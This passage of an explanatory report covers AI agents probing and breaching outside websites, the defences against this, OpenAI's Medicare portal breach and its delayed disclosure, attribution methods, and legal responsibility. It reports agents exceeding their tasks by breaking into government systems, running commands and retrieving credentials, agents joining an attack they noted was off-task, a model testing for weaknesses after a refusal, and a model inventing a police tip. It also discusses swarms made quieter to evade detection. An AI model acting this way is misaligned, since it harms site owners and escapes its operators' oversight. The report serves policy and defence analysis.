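Some public bodies have instead responded to AI by restricting what they publish. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* reports that NHS England told staff to make all source code repositories private by default from 11 May 2026. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, Willison (2026) links the decision to flaws reported through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model for defensive work.

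Terence Eden, who helped back up every NHS repository before it closed, made the most direct objection. In *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026), he argues that others have already copied the code and that AI tools can probe websites without it. Britain's Government Digital Service took a similar position on 14 May in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It accepts that published code helps attackers a little and that AI may increase this help, but it considers unrepaired weaknesses the greater danger, so it wants code to stay open by default. A department that closes some of its code must describe the attacker, what extra help publication gives them and how this could realistically lead to harm, and must review the exception periodically.

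NHS England's worry has some basis. The best agent in the code-review test described earlier found 78 per cent of known flaws when given the source code, and an outsider without the code has less information to work with. Keeping code private makes most sense when nobody has published it yet, but even then it only delays the discovery of flaws that somebody has to repair.

Data is a harder case than code, because a statistics office exists to publish data. If the office closed its data interface, it would fail its ordinary users, and agents with a question to answer would look for another way in.

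### Decoys

Decoys waste an attacker's time and money, and they can warn the defender. *The Fine Art of Frustrating the Adversary* (Burton, 2026) includes deception among the methods that eight Talos researchers recommend for making an attacker's next move slower and riskier. By the earlier estimate, a decoy that keeps an agent running on OpenAI's Sol busy for 200 steps instead of 40 raises the attacker's bill from $1.88 to $25.40. Keeping a task-driven agent busy is less attractive, because the extra requests go to the office's own servers.

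The warning may become more valuable than the delay. Kramarz compares most public attacks by agents so far to a penetration test, in which hired testers look for weaknesses without trying to hide. At RubyGems, a public library of code, agents flooded the registration system and uploaded so many packages that the maintainers knew within days. He expects swarms to become quieter once somebody trains or instructs them to put secrecy before speed, as a team imitating a real intruder would. This is a forecast, but the detectors in the SwarmReconGuard experiments did miss most of the disguised swarms. A planted access key raises an alarm the first time anybody uses it, even if the swarm is too quiet to set off alarms that depend on volume.

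Attackers can teach agents to recognise common decoys, so the office would have to vary its decoys. It must also keep them separate from its real systems, because a neglected decoy connected to the internal network poses the same risk as any other forgotten server.

### Faster patching

A patch closes a known flaw to every attacker at once, but an organisation with hundreds of patches waiting has to choose an order. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that binds US civilian agencies, sets each deadline according to whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate every step of using it, and whether they would gain partial or total control. Tenable, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, counts 16 resulting levels of urgency. For the most dangerous flaws, an agency must install the patch within three days and check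 whether an attacker has already got in. Agencies have more time to patch lower-risk flaws.

AI agents can change the answer to whether a flaw can be exploited automatically, even when the flaw itself stays the same. Exploitation that once needed a person to interpret each reply may no longer need one.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to patch flaws of all severities quickly in internet-facing services, because an attacker can cause serious harm by combining several minor ones. If an attack needs three minor flaws, fixing any one of them stops it, but an organisation that postpones all minor fixes leaves all three open. CISA's approach, by contrast, suits an agency that cannot patch everything quickly and must focus where a break-in is most likely.

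Fast patching sometimes breaks things. If the office installs 100 patches a year and one in 50 takes the website down for two hours, the site is down for four hours a year. The Australian agency therefore asks boards to accept a greater number of short outages, and to allow automatic installation where staff can easily undo a bad patch. The office could tolerate an outage on most days, but would want to avoid one on the morning it releases the inflation figure.

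Three days may still be too long, since the PaperCut attacker needed less than four hours to prepare. Patching also doesn't fix weak passwords, which were enough for the FortiGate attacker, or help with software that its maker no longer updates.

The number of patches is growing as well, partly because defenders use AI to look for flaws. Microsoft's monthly release in June 2026 contained 206, its largest ever. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to prepare for a rush of updates and to patch the devices at the edge of their networks first, then work inwards.

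The new deadlines will also affect American suppliers. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, agencies must review their contracts to ensure that the contractors who run their systems can meet the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, makes matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

### Defenders' own agents

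Defenders can run the same agents as attackers on their own systems, and some specialists expect this to cancel the attackers' advantage. In Bloomberg Tax's *Turbocharged Cyberattacks Are Coming Under Empowered AI Agents*, Matt Fredrikson of the AI security firm Gray Swan proposes that organisations run the most capable attacking agent against their own networks and patch whatever it finds. Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks adds that attackers have nothing left to discover once defenders have fixed the flaws.

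Defenders may well gain more than attackers from using agents to find flaws. They can give an agent the source code, the settings and a complete list of machines. They can also run it on a copy of the system, where damage does not matter and the agent does not have to hide. They do not need the most expensive model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that mid-tier models can match the leading ones if the software that plans their work and checks their results is good enough. A British official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* said the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

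The defender then has to repair the flaws the agents found. Suppose the statistics office's systems contain 100 flaws and its agents find 78 of them, the best model's rate in the code-review test. A hundred long visits by Sol would cost about $2,500. If each repair takes a developer a day at $60 an hour, the repairs would cost about $37,000, or 15 times as much as the visits. At five repairs a week, the office would need 16 weeks. These estimates leave out the work of checking false reports.

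An attacker needs only one of the flaws. Let $k$ be the number still unrepaired, and suppose the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding and using each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of a break-in is

$$1 - 0.9^k$$

With 78 flaws left, a break-in is practically certain. After half the repairs it is still 98 per cent likely, and with five flaws left it is 41 per cent likely. Real flaws are not independent, so the early repairs would help more than this, particularly if the office starts with the flaws that outsiders can reach. Switching off the test server would remove all of its flaws in an afternoon.

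Defenders benefit from the similarity of agents, because an attacker's copies of the same agent would also miss most of the 22 flaws that the office's agents missed. But that protection lasts only until a better model comes out, so the office would have to repeat its search with each major release, preferably before attackers do.

The claim of equal gains therefore holds only for organisations that can repair flaws about as fast as they find them, since one that already has a year's worth of known flaws to repair gains little from finding more. The Australian Signals Directorate states this condition and a second one, that defenders adopt the tools at least as quickly as attackers. The NCSC is more cautious. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the agency advises organisations not to rush into using AI to find flaws, and to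 ask first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it.

### What is new in the official advice

Most of what governments now recommend against AI-enabled attacks is long-standing basic security practice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists the fundamentals as fewer exposed systems, prompt patching, several layers of defence, more automation and better detection. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, addressed to Australian government bodies, warns of a "vulnerability storm" and asks them to apply existing rules consistently. The newer advice mostly concerns speed or the agents that an organisation runs itself.

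| Long-standing advice | What official guidance added in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Know which systems face the internet | Update the list every day |
| Patch dangerous flaws promptly | Patch within as little as three days, and accept more short outages |
| Prepare for incidents and keep backups | Approve some automatic responses in advance |
| Give each user and program as little access as possible | Apply the same rule to each agent, with its own identity and a way to halt it |

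Talos's advice divides in the same way. Kramarz wants organisations to rehearse a response plan that names who can make decisions, how staff will communicate if their usual channels are under attack, and which lawyers and police contacts to call. Security advisers have recommended such plans for many years, but organisations may now have much less time to carry them out. A plan that begins with a meeting would not have helped the high school that lost its network in seven minutes.

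In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told boards to ask whether their organisations could still respond if attacks took hours instead of days. If attacks take minutes, people have to make some decisions beforehand. The agency's guidance for large organisations limits automatic responses to narrow actions that staff can reverse. An organisation might let its software suspend a single account or disconnect a minor server, but not shut down the whole website. Because most alarms would be false, being able to undo a response matters as much as responding quickly.

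The advice specifically about agents is for those who run them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends isolated environments, short-lived credentials, network connections blocked by default and a way to stop an agent immediately. It also warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model.

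This offers little direct help to the owner of a website that other people's agents visit. But if operators followed the NCSC's advice on network connections, their agents could reach only approved addresses and would not reach the office's test server. ICAEW's *New AI agent risks and how to address them*, written for accountants, also tells organisations to restrict their agents' access to the open internet.

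### Small organisations

A school or a local archive may have nobody who could run an exposure budget or look after decoys, but it also has fewer systems to check. The small-business edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) is correspondingly short. It advises owners to turn off websites and features they no longer need, switch on automatic updates and make one person or supplier responsible for each site's security. They should also ask whoever is responsible how quickly they would notice a break-in and whether they could restore the site from a recent backup.

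Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC's warning about the wave of patches applies to organisations of any size. The NCSC recommends Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic protections. But organisations still need staff to do the work, and a school with nobody to repair flaws gains little from an agent's low-cost report of 30 of them.

For many small organisations, the most practical option is to have a competent supplier run the software. The supplier can patch it for all its customers at once and spread the cost of monitoring or signature checks among them. But a mistake by the supplier can also expose every customer. If the 395 organisations in the PaperCut campaign had all used one hosted service, their protection could have depended on whether the supplier installed a single patch promptly.

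Some measures need no supplier or special skill. The owner of DseWiki, the dormant German wiki, could have required approval for new contributors. Before the agents came, this rule would have inconvenienced at most about two people a year.

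## Who answers for probing that nobody ordered

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, has a 24-hour security centre, but it learned that an agent had been inside its statistics portal only because OpenAI told it. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

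### From the breach to the apology

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email |
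| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises publicly |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

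OpenAI took 83 days to send the first email. It took up to 54 days to discover the incident, then waited at least 29 more. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account.

OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but later that month it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Staff who relied on the email would have had no reason to change any passwords.

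Albanese also objected that OpenAI had written to a generic address. It was the address Services Australia provides for security tip-offs, which its staff check once a day. But OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher reporting a flaw would, and staff began by testing whether the flaw was real. A phone call saying that an AI model had already run commands on the server might have reached senior people sooner. OpenAI was not responsible for the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

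Some agencies waited longer to hear from OpenAI, which told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). OpenAI had considered the institute's case too minor to disclose because the activity "seemed consistent with public access", but OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. If disclosure depends on what an agent obtained, system owners will not hear about failed attempts, even though a later model might succeed.

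### What OpenAI promised

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The company is also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, when the earliest possible traces appear in the link scanner's records. The review has already found another incident, at the New South Wales national parks service.

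In the research environments concerned, agents now read stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. They can't run commands on a government server through a stored page. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently, but it hasn't offered a public test of this claim.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) lists further commitments: dedicated support for the affected agencies, cyber defence money from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to learn from the incidents.

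Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide during a test. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Orr may have been counting only from the time of discovery, but the delay before discovery also affects the organisation involved.

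### Tracing the sender

A web server records the network address that contacts it, so when an agent has a link scanner or a web archive fetch a page, the site's log will normally contain the intermediary's address and not the agent's. The Canadian archive's log would have shown requests about divorces coming from a Portuguese web archive. The intermediary may have a record of where the original request came from, but if that is a rented cloud server, the investigator then has to ask the cloud company who rented it.

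Outsiders could investigate these cases because both intermediaries publish records of what they fetch. Cable and colleagues gathered about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents and compared them with the activity on the German wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed as its own. Both sets of records showed requests for data from many of the same places, and the more elaborate requests through the link scanner dropped sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. The timing is strong evidence of a shared operator, since unrelated operators would have little reason to stop on the same day.

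Several clues together can justify a confident attribution, but only if they are independent. Suppose an investigator initially sees a one-in-five chance that a certain company sent some requests, then finds three clues, each five times as likely if the company did send them. If the clues are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 125:4, a probability of 97 per cent. But two of the clues, the target and the search method, may both follow from the same public benchmark question, which any developer can use. If those two count as one, the probability is 86 per cent.

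Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on the Australian institute to OpenAI's agents, and the company acknowledged its involvement, so their method has passed at least one check. Their evidence on the US Department of Education is weaker because the main clue is a tag that can be forged and appeared in only about one request in twenty. They made no confident attribution for the Canadian archive.

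Later cases have been harder still. In two of the three volunteer reports from October 2026 that Transluce lists, the model and the operator are unknown. One concerns searches of historical newspapers, and the other concerns a question about a jazz recording.

Public records are also far from complete. According to Information Age, the agent tried the Australian institute without success before it turned to the Medicare portal on 19 June. Cable and colleagues found attempts on the institute only from 20 and 21 June, so the link scanner probably recorded only some of the activity. The Medicare break-in came to light because OpenAI searched its own transcripts.

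Even a complete server log does not record why an agent visited. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister assumed someone had a commercial reason for wanting to know about spending on medicines. OpenAI says the question was a training exercise. The same report says the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing, twelve days after the email. The government therefore relied mainly on OpenAI, the organisation under investigation, for evidence.

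### Intent and knowledge

Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. Laws against unauthorised access make such a charge difficult, because they mostly depend on what a person intended or knew.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Other parts of the Act cover damage, including unintended damage if the access itself was intentional. Victims can sue under the Act for their losses, but not for the negligent design of software. That exclusion could block the claim that best fits task-driven probing, which is that a developer carelessly built an agent that breaks into computers.

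Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. The person must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. Causation is the easier part to prove, because the Code requires only conduct that "substantially contributes" to the access. OpenAI built the model, set the task and supplied the internet connection. But its staff had asked for a figure on skin medicines, and nothing public suggests that any of them knew on 19 June where the agent was.

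Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the incident "fundamentally unacceptable" but said the agent "wasn't asked to" break in. He meant the second remark as a warning about the technology, but it is close to what OpenAI's lawyers would argue in court.

An agent's written reasoning is evidence of what the company knew only if someone there read it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. If a human employee had written that, prosecutors would have had good evidence of knowledge, but an AI model is not a person under either law.

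The Australian Code offers prosecutors another route. A company has the required intention or knowledge if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly permitted the offence, and prosecutors can prove this by showing a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. They would have to persuade a court that running an agent with a live connection and reduced safeguards amounted to permission. This looks hard for what happened in June. It would be easier for a similar incident after mid-August, because by then OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

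The data must also be "restricted", meaning that an access control system limits who can reach it. The archived code that pointed to an address without a login would help the defence here. But OpenAI said in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. Prosecutors could argue that a public reporting tool limits visitors to its reports, whether or not it requires a password.

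### California's case

California has avoided most of these problems by suing under other laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He filed a complaint in San Francisco on 16 November.

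California is suing OpenAI on two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as a safe road or clean water. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. California does not have to prove on either ground that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state is asking for money and a court order to stop the risky activities.

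California argues that the harm was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes his claim that it was "only one of 80 known incidents" and the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state also accuses the company of misleading consumers and the public, and of knowingly testing a dangerous product without oversight. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

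The state's case may depend less on the figure of 80 incidents than on when OpenAI learned of each one and how much monitoring was reasonable at the time. An incident makes a later one foreseeable only if the company already knew about it, or should have. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August, so its staff did not know about it when the Hugging Face attack began in July. The state can reply that a company running such agents should have been monitoring them, and that the breach would then have been a clear warning.

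Another difficulty for the nuisance claim is that the attack at the centre of the complaint hit a private company, and the state will have to connect it to a danger that the public shares. According to Barmann, the state fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over something every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint of unfairness has some force, since Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems during tests. But it is a weak argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the problem, because a problem the whole industry recognises is easier to foresee. OpenAI would have a better defence if it showed that its precautions were as good as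 other developers', though a court could still find that all of them had done too little.

### Dividing the responsibility

The developer is the obvious candidate because it trains the model, decides what to reward and can look for misconduct before release. Marles blamed technology developed "without guardrails", and OpenAI accepts that the access should not have happened. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that nobody should rely on an agent to contain itself, and called for strong isolation that someone else enforces. OpenAI accepts much of this, but Kwon told the inquiry that the wider problem of safety would take a collective effort by countries and organisations.

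In Australia, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, meaning whoever sets the task and runs the agent. When a customer runs the agent instead, only the customer may know that a question about bakeries led to 50,000 requests, while only the developer may know that the model tends to test for weaknesses after a refusal. Orr could tell the Australian inquiry about Anthropic's own transcripts but not whether customers had used its models on government systems. He cited the company's policy of "zero data retention", under which it keeps no record. A business may have good reasons to want that privacy, but it means only the customer can answer a site owner's question.

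The intermediaries are arguably responsible because they sent the requests and could have limited them. A web archive that sends 200,000 requests to one government site in a day could reasonably slow down or ask who wants them. But if archives and scanners were liable for every request, volunteers and small organisations might close their services or stop publishing their records. Investigators would then lose the kind of evidence that exposed most of these cases.

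Site owners also bear some responsibility. Marles said the Medicare data "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence", and the government has since closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. In Victoria, somebody had left an access key exposed. The Australian inquiry is also meant to examine why the country's security agencies did not notice the breach themselves.

A rule from American negligence law helps to compare these claims. Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is careless when

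$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that a developer's agents expose each of 1,000 sites to a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000. Each owner has an expected loss of $1,000 and could reasonably decline to spend $5,000 on preventing it. The developer could contain its agents for $500,000. Since the expected losses add up to $1 million, the developer is careless if it does not.

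But thieves can use the same weaknesses. If they add $6,000 to each site's expected loss, the owner should pay for the $5,000 repair whatever the developer does. The owner and the developer can then both be careless, and the owner's carelessness does not excuse the developer's. The rule is hardest to apply to the operator, who often cannot estimate $P$ without information that the developer has.

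### Notice, records and names

Australian policy has so far focused on notification. The government ordered a rapid review of what AI companies must report and whether existing laws are adequate, and Information Age expects the incident to strengthen the case for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI's task force, which will consist of outside local experts, is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

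A reporting deadline alone would have helped only moderately. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 57 days after the breach, instead of on 10 September. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run. Reviewing runs later is slow and expensive. OpenAI's review covers billions of runs and, as Bot Mutiny reports, costs more than half a million dollars a day.

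Legislators would also have to choose what triggers a notice. If every unusual request counted, agencies could receive thousands of notices, and Services Australia took a day and a half to find one. A rule limited to successful access would not have notified the Australian institute. A rule that covered both successful access and deliberate attempts to get past a control would include the institute but not sites that agents only burdened with searches. The notice would need to state plainly that an agent had acted on the system, and what it took, so that nobody mistakes it for a routine report of a flaw.

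A company needs records to notify the owners of sites its agents have probed. If an owner asks whether the agents visited on a certain morning, the company needs the time and destination of each outgoing request and some way to find the run that sent it. Storage is not a major obstacle. At 500 bytes per request, records of all 200,000 requests to the Education Department would take up about 100 megabytes. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because a list of destinations can reveal what a customer is researching. To limit that risk, a company could keep the list without the conversations, delete it after a year and search it only when a site reports a problem. Notification of the Medicare breach would have required at least two months of records.

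The owner also has to know which company to ask. Signed requests would help, but an intermediary that fetches a page for an agent sends its own request. The agent's signature is lost unless the intermediary passes it on, so a duty to identify agents would have to cover intermediaries such as scanners and archives. The identifier could be a random code for each run, which the operator could use to look up the task but the site could not. For models downloaded and run on people's own machines, the developer has no traffic to log, so these duties would have to fall on the operator or the company that rents out the hardware.
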